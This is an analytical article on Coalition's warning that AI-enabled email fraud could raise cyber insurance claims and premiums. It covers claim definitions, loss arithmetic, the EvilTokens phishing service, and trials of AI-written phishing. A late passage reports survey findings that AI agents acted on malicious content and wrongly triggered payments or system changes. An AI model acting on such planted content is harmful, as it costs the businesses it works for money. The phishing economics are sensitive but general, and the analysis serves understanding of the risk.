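# Coalition's warning that AI cyberattacks could raise insurance claims and premiums

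## What Coalition warned of, and the insurance terms needed to follow it

Cyber insurance pays businesses for losses from cyberattacks and related fraud. A policy may cover the cost of restoring data, income lost while systems are down, legal bills, ransom payments and money that an employee mistakenly sends to a criminal. Insurers worldwide wrote nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, according to a Munich Re report that S&P Global cited. In November 2026 the trade press reported a warning from Coalition, an American cyber insurance specialist, that attacks using artificial intelligence could raise both claims and premiums.

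### The warning and its wording

Coalition set out its view of AI over the autumn of 2026, and its emphasis shifted slightly during that time. By 19 October its website had a study of the subject, *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), which draws on anonymized claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders. In a fairly guarded outline, Coalition says the study will show where AI has driven spikes in claims, where it has not yet done so, and which stages of an attack criminals still carry out by hand. The outline also lists harms outside the usual cyber incident, including reputational damage from deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice) and the abuse of lawsuits on a scale that AI makes possible. It does not mention the price of insurance.

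In *Coalition*, a news report of 16 November for the security news site eSecurity Planet, Underhill (2026) summarized the company's position as a warning that AI attacks "could increase insurance claims and premiums" as two kinds of crime become more frequent. The first is business email compromise (BEC), which Coalition uses to mean an attacker gaining access to a business mailbox. The second is financial fraud, and the main example here is the theft of money through a false payment instruction. The headline mentions the rise in claims but not the rise in premiums.

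On 1 December, Woods (2026), a Coalition employee, made the case under his own name in the trade magazine *Viewpoint*. He began with an insurance claim that the company had handled that year. An employee of the insured business joined a Microsoft Teams call with a deepfake of the parent organization's chief executive. They discussed a confidential acquisition in Asia, and the caller referred the employee to a fake outside law firm that would supposedly help with the transaction. The employee signed a fake non-disclosure agreement, checked the payment instructions with the supposed lawyer and transferred $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. The claim shows that such frauds can succeed against insured businesses, but not how common they are, and Woods did not present it as evidence of that.

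Woods, whom Intelligent Insurer's *Leaders in cyber* identifies as Coalition's head of emerging risk, then asked how widely attackers have taken up AI and how this affects insurance claims. He answered that it depends on the crime, and that AI has the greatest immediate effect where attackers can most easily automate something they already do. He described the overall frequency of cyber claims as relatively stable from 2022 through 2025, except for BEC, where claims frequency rose 30% in late 2025 and the rise continued into 2026. His point was narrower than the headline of two weeks earlier might suggest. AI may be driving up one common kind of claim but not every kind, and there is some reason to expect others to follow.

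In both his headline and his summary, Underhill writes that premiums "could" rise, but he gives no size or date for the rise. This makes the warning hard to refute as it stands. A 2% rise in cyber premiums in 2029 would be consistent with it, and so would a doubling in 2027. If premiums fell in both years, a defender could still say that they would have fallen further without AI.

"Claims" and "premiums" are also ambiguous. "Claims" can mean the number of claims or the money insurers pay out on them, and these can move in opposite directions. "Premiums" can mean what one business pays or what the whole market takes in. The market total can grow simply because more businesses buy insurance. The Munich Re report forecasts a market of about $28 billion by 2030, but growth from new buyers would not show that AI had made cover more expensive for anyone. The warning should be tested on the reading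 that matters to a business, which is that a given policyholder will pay more for cover than it otherwise would have.

### Coalition as a company

Coalition sells cyber insurance and security services, mostly to small and midsize firms. InsurerBrain's *Coalition*, a wiki-style company profile, classes it as a managing general agent. Such a firm sells and manages policies on behalf of insurers, which supply the capital, or "capacity", that pays the claims. Coalition launched in December 2017 with capacity from Swiss Re Corporate Solutions and Argo, and has since added Arch, Ascot, Aspen and Lloyd's of London, among others. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber MGA Coalition launches in UK with Allianz backing, London market veterans* (2022) reported that Coalition entered the British market in September 2022 under a multi-year agreement with a division of the German insurer Allianz. By September 2026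 Coalition and Allianz Commercial had finalized a global partnership.

The term "managing general agent" does not fully describe Coalition, which also owns a licensed insurer, Coalition Insurance Company, and can issue policies through it. In a post of 9 November 2026, Coalition's chief revenue officer, Shawn Ram, argued that the firm had outgrown the label. Coalition still relies on other insurers' capital, however, so it does not fully control its prices. If claims rise far enough to worry those insurers, they can ask for higher premiums or put up less capital.

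Coalition combines insurance with security services, an approach it calls "Active Insurance". Its platform scans policyholders' internet-facing systems and alerts them to weaknesses, and an affiliated company helps them respond after an attack. In November 2025 Coalition bought Wirespeed, whose software detects attacks and responds to them automatically. According to InsurerBrain, policyholders who take up Coalition's detection and response service can get a credit of up to 12.5% on their premium. Combining the two businesses gives Coalition an unusually close view of attacks on its customers and a commercial interest in how seriously businesses take them.

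How far Coalition's experience applies to other insurers depends on who its customers are. InsurerBrain gives an upper limit of $5 billion in annual revenue for American customers and £1 billion for British ones, with British premiums starting at £111. Most of Coalition's business is with firms well toward the small end of that range. It has more recently begun to advertise cover for large enterprises, but the claims data behind the warning come mainly from smaller firms, and large companies can suffer different kinds of losses. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from a big general insurer, describes a carmaker that suffered massive losses when an attack shut down its production and now faces several class-action lawsuits. A rise in email fraud would matter a good deal to an insurer of dental practices and building contractors but might be minor for an insurer of carmakers.

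### From a claim to a premium

Coalition warned that AI cyberattacks could raise insurance claims and the price of insurance. A policyholder is the business that buys the insurance, and a claim is its request for payment under the policy after a loss. The number of claims differs from the number of attacks because failed attacks and attacks on uninsured businesses produce no claims.

Suppose that an insurer has 1,000 policies, and that in one year it receives 15 claims of $100,000 each. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the part of each loss that a policyholder normally bears itself.)

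Claims frequency is the number of claims in a year divided by the number of policies, here 15 / 1,000 = 1.5%. Claims severity is the average loss per claim, here $100,000. Expected loss is frequency times severity, the average yearly claims cost per policy:

1.5% × $100,000 = $1,500

The premium is what a policyholder pays for cover. It has to be higher than $1,500 because the insurer must also pay its staff and the brokers who sell its policies, hold capital against bad years and make a profit. If the premium is $2,500, the insurer collects $2.5 million and pays out $1.5 million. Its loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums, is 60%.

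When the number of claims rises, the effect on the premium depends on how large the added claims are. The table below compares the ordinary year with two years in which the same insurer receives five extra claims. The extra claims are as large as the usual ones in one year and only $20,000 each in the other.

| | Ordinary year | Five extra claims of $100,000 | Five extra claims of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
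| Number of claims | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Claims frequency | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Claims severity | $100,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Total claims cost | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected loss per policy | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Loss ratio at a $2,500 premium | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| Premium that brings the loss ratio back to 60% | $2,500 | $3,333 | $2,667 |

Claim frequency rises by a third in both cases. If the extra claims are large, the insurer also has to raise the premium by a third to restore its old loss ratio. If they are small, it has to raise the premium by only about 7%, and the average cost per claim falls even though no individual claim costs less. A percentage rise in the number of claims is therefore little help in predicting premiums unless one also knows what the additional claims cost.

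Coalition's real figures for 2025 are close to the invented ones. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives a claims frequency of 1.54% and an average claim of $116,000, both from Coalition's annual claims report. Together they imply an expected loss of about $1,790 per policy. In 2025, the last full year before the warning, frequency rose while severity fell by 19%, which pushed the expected loss in opposite directions. The deepfake case that Woods described, at $190,000, was about 1.6 times the average claim.

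A change in claim frequency is more informative when an insurer has more policies. If claims arrive independently, the normal year-to-year scatter in their number is roughly the square root of that number. For the invented insurer, this is about 4 claims on a base of 15, so a jump to 19 could easily be chance. An insurer with 100,000 policies and a frequency of 1.54% would expect 1,540 claims, with a scatter of about 39, or 2.5%. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders, so a rise of 10% or more in its overall frequency would be very unlikely to come from chance alone, though it could still come from something other than AI. Assuming independence also understates the scatter, because a flaw in one widely used program can expose thousands of policyholders in the same week.

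Premiums also lag losses. An insurer sets the premium at the start of a policy and learns the cost of claims only later. Chubb describes this lag in insurance generally and names the frequency and severity of claims as the main drivers of changes in premiums. Policies usually run for a year, so a wave of claims late in one year would affect most policyholders' bills, if at all, during the next year or later. When Coalition issued its warning, the insurers in S&P Global's reporting still regarded claims as manageable and prices as sufficient. Given the lag, that is only weak evidence against the forecast.

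### The warning as an argument

With these terms, the warning can be stated as a chain of four premises that can be checked against evidence, each building on the one before. If any premise fails, AI may still make life worse for fraud victims, but it would not raise premiums in this way. The premises can also hold only weakly, in which case a large effect early in the chain can lead to a modest effect on price, as the example with small claims showed.

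1. **AI makes email fraud cheaper.** The cost in question is the criminal's: the labor, skill and time that it takes to deceive a business or get into its mailbox, and then to find something there worth stealing.

2. **Cheaper fraud produces more claims.** For this to hold, criminals have to use the savings to attack more businesses or to attack them more effectively, and enough of the additional attacks have to succeed against businesses with insurance.

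3. **More claims produce larger losses for insurers.** Frequency can rise without any increase in expected loss if severity falls far enough to offset it. The premise needs the additional claims to outweigh whatever is making the average claim cheaper.

4. **Larger losses produce higher premiums.** An insurer whose loss ratio has gone up can charge more, but it can also accept a thinner margin in order to keep its customers, or keep the price where it is and cover less.

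## What counts as business email compromise, funds transfer fraud and an AI-enabled attack

Coalition counts an attack as business email compromise (BEC) only if criminals "gain access to an organization's email account", according to a claims report quoted in KnowBe4's *Email-based Attacks Accounted for Most Cyber Insurance Claims Last Year* (2025). An email sent from an address one character different from the chief executive's does not qualify. The attacker doesn't have to steal any money. Even if a criminal only reads the mail, the insurer still has to pay for lawyers, investigators and notices to people whose data may have leaked.

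Funds transfer fraud (FTF) is the theft of money through a fraudulent payment or payment instruction. Coalition's *Funds Transfer Fraud* describes it as redirecting or changing payment information to steal. A criminal can do this by breaking into a mailbox, sending a fake invoice, impersonating an executive or using a stolen banking password. One incident can involve both BEC and FTF, because BEC is defined by how the attacker got in and FTF by what the attacker took.

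Social engineering is the method of deceiving a person into an act that serves the attacker. Attackers can use it at either stage, to get an employee to give up a password or approve a payment. The FBI defines ransomware as malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until someone pays. Coalition's category is slightly wider, since 15% of its ransomware claims in 2025 involved stolen data but no blocked systems. Unlike FTF victims, who usually believe they are paying a supplier or a colleague, ransomware victims who pay know the money is going to a criminal.

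The insurance industry does not always distinguish between these terms. In a post about recovering stolen money, Coalition treats funds transfer fraud, impersonation scams and social engineering as names for the same kind of scheme. Some policies use "funds transfer fraud" more narrowly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit's Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022) discusses one that covered fraudulent instructions "directing a financial institution" to pay. The insurer refused a claim because the criminal had instructed an employee, who then instructed the bank, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) warns that such terms still cause confusion over an ordinary email impersonating an executive.

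An insurance policy may not have a heading for BEC. The policy Coalition issued to an English town council for 2025–26 has separate sections for ransomware, for funds transfer fraud and social engineering, for impersonation and for invoice manipulation, but none for BEC. The costs of a mailbox break-in would have to come under other headings, such as breach response. A count of BEC claims therefore depends on how Coalition classifies incidents, and readers cannot reproduce it just by checking which section of the policy covered each claim.

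### From a stolen login to a stolen payment

In one claim that Coalition describes, attackers got into an employee's email account, watched the inbox for months and then sent convincing fake emails that brought them $1.3 million. In many similar cases, an employee enters a password on a fake login page and the attacker uses it to sign in to the mailbox. The incident counts as business email compromise (BEC) as soon as the attacker signs in.

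The attacker then looks for something worth stealing, such as a large invoice due soon, and emails the accounts department in the supplier's usual tone, with the right name and amount but a different bank account. At this point the incident is still only BEC. If a clerk calls the supplier on a known number and learns that its bank details haven't changed, the business still has to deal with the break-in but has lost no money to the thief. If the clerk pays, the incident becomes FTF.

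It also matters whose mailbox the attacker entered. If it was the supplier's, the buyer loses money although nobody broke into its systems, and the supplier may be left with an unpaid invoice. Coalition sells separate cover for the supplier's loss, called "invoice manipulation". A single crime can thus produce two claims of different types, possibly with two different insurers.

### What Coalition's 2025 claims consisted of

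Coalition divided its 2025 claims into five groups. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives the shares of the three largest, and Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* adds the other two.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 31% | An attacker's entry to a mailbox |
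| Funds transfer fraud | 27% | Money stolen through a false payment or instruction |
| Ransomware | 21% | Extortion over blocked systems, stolen data or both |
| Miscellaneous first-party loss | 17% | The policyholder's other losses, including those from impersonation of its email or domain |
| Third-party allegations | 4% | Complaints by outsiders about privacy or security failures |

The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that Coalition puts each claim in only one group. Yet 52% of FTF events began with BEC. Coalition seems to count these as FTF, because its average BEC loss of $27,000 is far too low to include the stolen payments. If so, the 31% share for BEC understates how often attackers got into mailboxes. FTF events that began with BEC made up about 14% of all claims (52% of 27%), which would bring the share of claims involving a mailbox break-in to roughly 45%.

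By the same calculation, about 31% (14 out of 45) of the break-ins that led to a claim ended in a stolen payment. Claims Journal (2025) reported a similar figure for the year before, when nearly 30% of BEC claims involved funds transfer fraud.

Under this way of counting, BEC claims can rise because attackers broke into more mailboxes, or because they broke into the same number but stole a payment through fewer of them, since a break-in without a theft stays in the BEC group. In 2025 BEC claims became more frequent and FTF claims less frequent, which fits the second explanation. The 30% rise that Woods reported for late 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of more break-ins than it looks, unless FTF claims that began in a mailbox held steady over the same months.

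According to Coalition, social engineering played a part in 71% of funds transfer fraud events. In another 20%, the criminal sent false instructions straight to a bank without deceiving an employee. About 9% fit neither description.

In 39% of funds transfer fraud (FTF) events, investigators did not confirm an email compromise. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) links this to attackers who use stolen passwords to go directly to financial systems instead of spending weeks manipulating an employee. Instructions sent straight to banks made up only 20% of FTF events, so this can explain at most about half of the 39%. Even if all the straight-to-bank events and all the unclassified ones belonged to the 39%, the remaining 10% of FTF events would have involved social engineering without a confirmed break-in. A fake invoice from a lookalike address would fit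 this group, and so might a break-in at a supplier or one that left too little evidence to confirm.

### The FBI's category

The other much-cited count of BEC comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines BEC as a scam that targets businesses, or individuals who work with them, and leads to unauthorized transfers of money. Criminals may use email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meeting applications. An earlier notice, the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), describes the scam as "frequently" involving a compromised account, which implies that it sometimes does not. Another notice, the FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, defines BEC as the use of email to impersonate an executive or other employee, and does not mention a compromised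 account. If a fake email from the boss leads to a payment, the FBI can count it as BEC, while Coalition would count it as FTF.

The FBI's category is wider than Coalition's in this respect, but it may not include everything Coalition calls BEC. IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type and has separate types for data breaches and phishing, so a break-in in which the attacker only copied files could well go under one of those. The average losses also suggest the two bodies are counting different things. The FBI's figures average about $123,000 per BEC complaint, which is much closer to Coalition's average for FTF ($141,000) than to its average for BEC.

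The totals are also hard to compare because they cover different groups. IC3 received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025 from businesses and private individuals, whether or not they had insurance. Coalition counts claims among a known number of policyholders, so unlike the FBI, it can calculate a frequency. A rise in the FBI's number might come from more crime or from more victims knowing where to report it.

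The trade press sometimes mixes the two meanings of BEC. Canadian Underwriter's *How cybercriminals are attacking your business clients in 2026* (2026) reports Coalition's BEC figures but describes BEC as criminals impersonating a company's leaders. A reader would conclude that fake emails from executives had increased, when Coalition had measured break-ins.

### What makes an attack AI-enabled

An attack is AI-enabled if AI carried out or materially improved at least one of the attacker's steps. By one test, an improvement is material if the step would have failed, taken much longer or reached far fewer victims without AI. The victim's own AI does not count, just as an employee who falls for a fake invoice is not an attacker.

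This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what the attacker did, and the victim and the insurer mostly see the results. The FBI uses a simpler test, marking a complaint as "AI Related" if the information in it refers to AI. In 2025, 135 BEC complaints, or about 0.5%, met that test. This figure measures how often victims mentioned AI, which could be far from how often criminals used it. The FBI suspects that such counts are too low, at least for investment scams. It takes the gap between AI-related losses and total losses from those scams as evidence that many victims don't realize AI was involved. The gap alone cannot show that, because it would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

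According to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but it does not make the top 20 in Allianz's claims data. Allianz says that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims and that many of these losses end up under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. Michael Daum, who leads its center for AI claims, thinks the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but insurers that do not record the use of AI cannot tell from their files how many such losses they are missing. The losses Allianz describes also go beyond attacks and include cases in which a company's own use of AI goes wrong.

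### Four hard cases

Woods's account of the $190,000 call, in which a deepfake imitated the chief executive, mentions no mailbox break-in, so under Coalition's definitions the case is FTF through social engineering, not BEC. The FBI's definition of BEC includes virtual meetings, so it could cover this case. The attack was AI-enabled because imitating the executive was one of its main steps. The claims file should show this, since the employee can describe the call and the real executive can deny making it, but it might not show whether a chatbot also wrote the fake non-disclosure agreement. Deepfakes probably make up a larger share of the AI-enabled attacks that insurers recognize than of those that occur, because victims see and hear what the AI produced.

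The category of a phishing email that a chatbot polished depends on what happens next. If nobody falls for the email, there is normally no claim. If the attacker gets into a mailbox, it is BEC, and if money is stolen, it is FTF. Whether the attack is AI-enabled depends on how much the chatbot contributed. Correcting the punctuation in an email that would have worked anyway is not a material improvement, but helping a criminal write convincingly in a language he does not speak, or write a separate message for each of 5,000 businesses, would be. The claims file would almost never settle the question, because it contains the finished email but not the drafts, and plenty of people write good emails without help. This makes the effect of AI hard to measure. Nearly all phishing could soon be AI-enabled if every polished email counts, and the label would no longer help distinguish attacks, but excluding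 all of them would miss one of the simplest ways in which AI could make fraud cheaper.

An attacker might break into a mailbox, have an AI model read 20,000 messages to find unpaid invoices, and then write the false payment request himself. The incident would start as business email compromise and become funds transfer fraud if the business paid. It would be AI-enabled even though a person wrote the only message the victim read, because the AI carried out a step that would have taken a person days. A keyword search for "invoice" would not count as AI. The claim file would show that someone entered the mailbox, and access logs might show messages being opened faster than anyone could read them. That would point to software, but not necessarily to AI. The victim would have no reason to mention AI to the FBI either. The stage-by-stage approach in Coalition's AI briefing is right for cases like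 this, provided that investigators can find enough evidence about each stage.

More companies now let AI agents, programs that can act on an employee's behalf, read email and handle payments. If an attacker sends such an agent a false invoice and it pays, the loss is funds transfer fraud (FTF). Nobody broke into a mailbox, and strictly speaking there was no social engineering, because the attacker deceived software and not a person. The attack isn't AI-enabled either if the criminal wrote the invoice by hand. But AI would probably feature prominently in the claim file, since the company's records would show that an agent made the payment. An insurer that searched its claims for the word "AI" would therefore find this case but miss the case of the automated mailbox search.

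Such payments could raise claims, though Coalition's warning concerns a different cause, criminals using AI. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 501 American IT and security leaders that the email security company IRONSCALES commissioned. In the survey, 77% said that an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorized content in the past year, a figure that includes agents that only summarized a phishing email. About a quarter of respondents reported a confirmed or suspected case in which an AI tool had wrongly triggered a payment, a workflow, a support ticket or a system change. Among companies that use agents, 30% let them reach finance, billing, procurement or payment systems. IRONSCALES has no data on financial losses and did not ask about insurance, so its survey cannot show how many of these mistakes led to claims. Insurers may also dispute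 such claims, because cover for social engineering is often worded for cases in which an employee was deceived.

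## First premise: AI makes email fraud cheaper to carry out

An attack pays when the criminal's chance of success times the amount he expects to take is greater than what the attempt costs him:

p × T > c

Here p is the chance that an attempt ends in stolen money, T is the amount stolen, and c is the cost of one attempt in labor, tools and computing.

As an invented example, suppose that 0.5% of attempts succeed and that each success brings in $20,000. The average attempt then brings in $100. If each attempt takes $200 of labor, the criminal loses money, but if software does the same work for $5 of computing, he makes an average of $95 per attempt. Software that succeeds less often than a person could therefore still be profitable.

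| | By hand | Automated, equally successful | Automated, half as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Average value of an attempt | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Cost of an attempt | $200 | $5 | $5 |
| Average profit per attempt | −$100 | $95 | $45 |
| Expected result of 1,000 attempts | $100,000 loss | $95,000 profit | $45,000 profit |

A lower cost also makes more businesses worth attacking. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a criminal who spends $200 on each attempt must steal more than $40,000 per success to profit. At $5 per attempt, the threshold falls to $1,000. A firm whose largest invoice is $8,000 would be worth attacking only at the lower cost, however weak its defenses. This matters for Coalition because most of its customers are small businesses.

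Ordinary phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to click, log in or pay, may not have paid well before chatbots. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, cite a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues, which suggested that phishing was so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up. Heiding and colleagues' own economic analysis found that AI automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. That multiple depends heavily on how small the original profit was, so the absolute cost of an attempt is a better guide. In the invented example, a criminal who cleared $1 per attempt by hand would clear 95 times as much with the software, and for one who had been losing money there is no meaningful multiple.

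A criminal pays that cost in stages, although the formula treats it as a single sum. Every attempt needs a target and a message. Only the few that gain access to a mailbox need someone to read the mail, and even fewer bring in money that has to be moved. Savings at the early stages therefore apply to far more attempts than savings at the end.

### Which stages AI speeds up

Email fraud has roughly six stages. The criminal chooses a target, writes to it, takes over an account, reads the mail, asks for a payment and moves the money. Some frauds skip a stage. For example, a fake invoice from a lookalike address needs no account takeover.

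Woods lists the manual work that used to limit BEC: writing phishing messages, stealing login details, getting into mailboxes and finding valuable information there. He writes that AI can increasingly automate all of this, which lets criminals attack at a scale that was previously "difficult or uneconomical". His list covers the second, third and fourth stages. There is also good experimental evidence that AI can automate the first. In Heiding and colleagues' study, an AI tool searched the web for information about each target and produced an accurate profile in 88% of cases.

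A language model probably saves criminals the most money on reading mailboxes, at least per account they break into, because it replaces days of a person's work. Criminals can also use it to read every stolen mailbox instead of only the most promising ones.

Woods's list leaves out the last two stages. AI can draft a payment request, and the deepfake claim he describes shows that it can also help deliver one through impersonation. But a person usually has to choose when to make the request, answer the accounts department's questions and decide when to give up. Better text also does little to help fraudsters move the money, which requires bank accounts, people willing to lend their names to them, and getting the funds out before a bank can recall them.

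In the outline of its AI briefing, Coalition does not name the stages that are still manual, but it promises an estimate of how long they will remain so. Judging from Woods's list, the most likely ones are requesting payment and moving money.

### EvilTokens

By 2026 criminals could rent several of these stages as a package. EvilTokens, a phishing service for breaking into Microsoft 365 accounts, appeared in February. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026), published on 22 September, says the service quickly became one of the top services of its kind and announces that Microsoft and its partners have disrupted it.

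Customers of the phishing kit paid $1,500 to start and $500 a month after that, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), a news account of Microsoft's findings. They got 44 ready-made email themes, hosting on services that a target's security team would already trust, and an AI assistant. The operator ran it much like an ordinary software business, advertising on the messaging app Telegram, supplying video tutorials and paying for referrals in cryptocurrency.

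After the break-in, the AI assistant read the stolen mailbox and worked out who in the company could move money. Heaton (2026), in *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger*, adds that it identified who trusted whom and where a fake invoice was most likely to be paid. Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit said that the AI "helped them decide who to target, who to impersonate". Criminals could subscribe to a service that used AI to search a stolen mailbox for payment opportunities.

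AI also varied the messages. The security company Huntress reports in *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* that no two phishing messages were identical in a single wave against 344 victim organizations. Defenders often catch a campaign by spotting many copies of the same email, which is harder when every message is different. Writing 344 separate messages by hand would be possible but tedious and expensive.

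In about seven months, customers of EvilTokens got into more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organizations. The targets included wholesalers, builders, financial firms and property companies, which Heaton describes as ordinary firms that pay and chase invoices by email. Many Coalition customers would also fit that description. Microsoft seized 50 websites and more than 150 supporting domains, and London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men and released them on bail while it continued to investigate.

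A customer who subscribed for all seven months would have paid at most $5,000. Coalition's average FTF loss in 2025 was $141,000, so one theft of that size would have covered the fee about 28 times, before the criminal paid whoever moved the money. The fee also didn't depend on the number of targets, so a customer who attacked 1,000 businesses in a month would have paid 50 cents in fees for each.

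It is harder to say how much of this success was due to AI. EvilTokens could get into accounts without the victim's password, so the extra login check many companies rely on did not stop it. In April 2026 Microsoft described a campaign that was consistent with the emergence of EvilTokens and had a higher success rate than earlier attacks using the same login technique. Microsoft credited automation and an improvement to the technique. Some of that was presumably ordinary software, so the 12,000 inboxes reflect the combined effect of everything EvilTokens used, not just AI.

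Huntress found that attacks using this login technique rose 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Okta, which sells login security, reports signs in *Device code phishing* that some criminals had switched to the technique from another phishing method, so part of the surge was probably existing crime in a new form. EvilTokens also cannot have started the rise in BEC claims that Coalition saw in late 2025, because the service did not exist yet.

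### Trials of AI-written phishing

Controlled trials can isolate AI's contribution better than criminal cases can, because researchers decide who receives which email. But the trials mostly measure clicks on a link, and a click is an early step toward stealing a login and an even earlier one toward stealing a payment.

Heiding and colleagues ran a trial of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the recipient, in 2024 and released the first version of their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that December. They recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering $5 as a gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. In the group that received ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% both for emails written by human experts and for emails that AI researched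 and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

The gap in click rates between the ordinary scams and the other emails is large enough to take seriously, but the finding that AI did as well as the experts is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. The participants had also signed up to receive emails, which probably made them more likely to click than an accounts clerk. The main models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best available, so the trial is mainly of historical interest.

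*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several later, larger trials. In a 2025 trial, Weinz and colleagues sent phishing emails to 36,699 people at organizations of different sizes and saw click rates above 30% for AI-written messages, particularly in smaller companies. Some of the AI messages did better than traditional ones. Bethany and colleagues, in a university trial with 9,129 participants, found that AI could match human writers at phishing that appears to come from inside the organization. Neither team tailored its emails to individuals, so these trials show only that AI can write a convincing template. Templates were already cheap, because one person can write a single email and send it to everybody.

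Czybik and colleagues worked with a German university to test tailored emails, the more expensive kind. The university had 7,741 employees, and the researchers found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of them. For most of this group, AI models searched the web using the email address, summarized the results about that person and wrote a tailored message. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, using the same information. Everybody else received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI.

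| Type of email | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The two generic emails did about equally well, so AI writing alone gave no advantage. The benefit came from tailoring, which the human researcher did much better. But the researcher needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails, or about seven minutes each, while the AI system produced 4,010 for about $120, or just under three cents each. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a human-written email costs $3.50. Given the click rates, each click costs about $14 by hand and 30 cents with AI, so the AI was almost 50 times cheaper per click despite being less than half as persuasive. The three cents exclude the work of building the system, but a criminal would have to do that only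 once, or could rent one.

Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. The personalized emails went only to staff about whom public information was available, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. Click rates in subgroups of these people ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, with a simple average a little under 6%, which would make the personalized emails less than twice as effective. More information about a target didn't help. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the personalized emails, compared with more than 12% for the others, apparently because the models kept less closely to the facts when they had more of them.

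Some conditions of the trial made clicking less likely than in a real attack. The university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming and trained them regularly, and the researchers used small open models that run on a single processor. The university also let the test emails through its spam filter, which could have raised the click rates. That may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. We don't know how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to give up a login or pay an invoice, and a trial of this kind could hardly measure that. The cost result is more reliable than any of the click rates, because an AI email would still be much cheaper than seven minutes of skilled work even if its true price were ten times the estimate.

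### Unskilled criminals, stolen money and better filters

Criminals who lack the skill to commit email fraud can rent tools that supply it. EvilTokens gave low-skilled attackers the infrastructure, the messages and the tools for avoiding detection, according to Okta, and its video tutorials suggest that the operator expected customers who needed teaching. The trial at the German university offers some support for the view that AI does little for people who don't already know how to commit fraud, since an expert with seven minutes easily beat the machine. But even if no novice ever succeeds, email fraud has become cheaper if an experienced gang can attack ten times as many businesses with the same staff.

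A more serious objection is that stolen money is hard to move. If AI doesn't make this easier, the difficulty might limit email fraud as a whole. How much it does so depends on whether the constraint is the price of moving money or the amount that can be moved.

The price of moving stolen money has a limited effect, because a criminal pays it only after a theft succeeds, as a share of the take. If the people who move the money keep half, the take in the invented example falls from $20,000 to $10,000. An automated attempt with a 0.25% chance of success is then worth $25 and still costs only $5. Even if they kept 80%, the attempt would be worth $10 and would still be profitable. An attempt by hand, which was already losing money, would lose more.

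A shortage of capacity would have more effect. If criminals have only enough bank accounts and helpers to handle 100 thefts a month, cheaper emails would not let them carry out 200. They could still use the cheap attacks to find the 100 largest payments, so victims' losses might grow even if the number of thefts did not. The objection is also weaker against a rise in BEC claims than against a rise in FTF claims, because BEC claims do not depend on a theft.

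AI can also help defenders, who might reduce the chance of success faster than criminals reduce their costs. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine 381 emails, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing without flagging any legitimate messages. In the invented example, a filter that stopped 97.25% of otherwise successful attacks would cut the value of an attempt from $100 to $2.75, and the criminal would lose money again even at a cost of $5 per attempt.

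That would be an excellent result if it held up in practice, but only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 20 would still have about a 40% chance of classifying all 18 correctly, and few businesses would accept losing that much legitimate mail. Criminals can also test their messages against a filter before sending them, and a filter on incoming mail doesn't stop an attacker who is already in a mailbox from reading it. Still, better filters could well offset part of the fall in criminals' costs, especially at firms that pay for them.

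### Faster and cheaper, but not new

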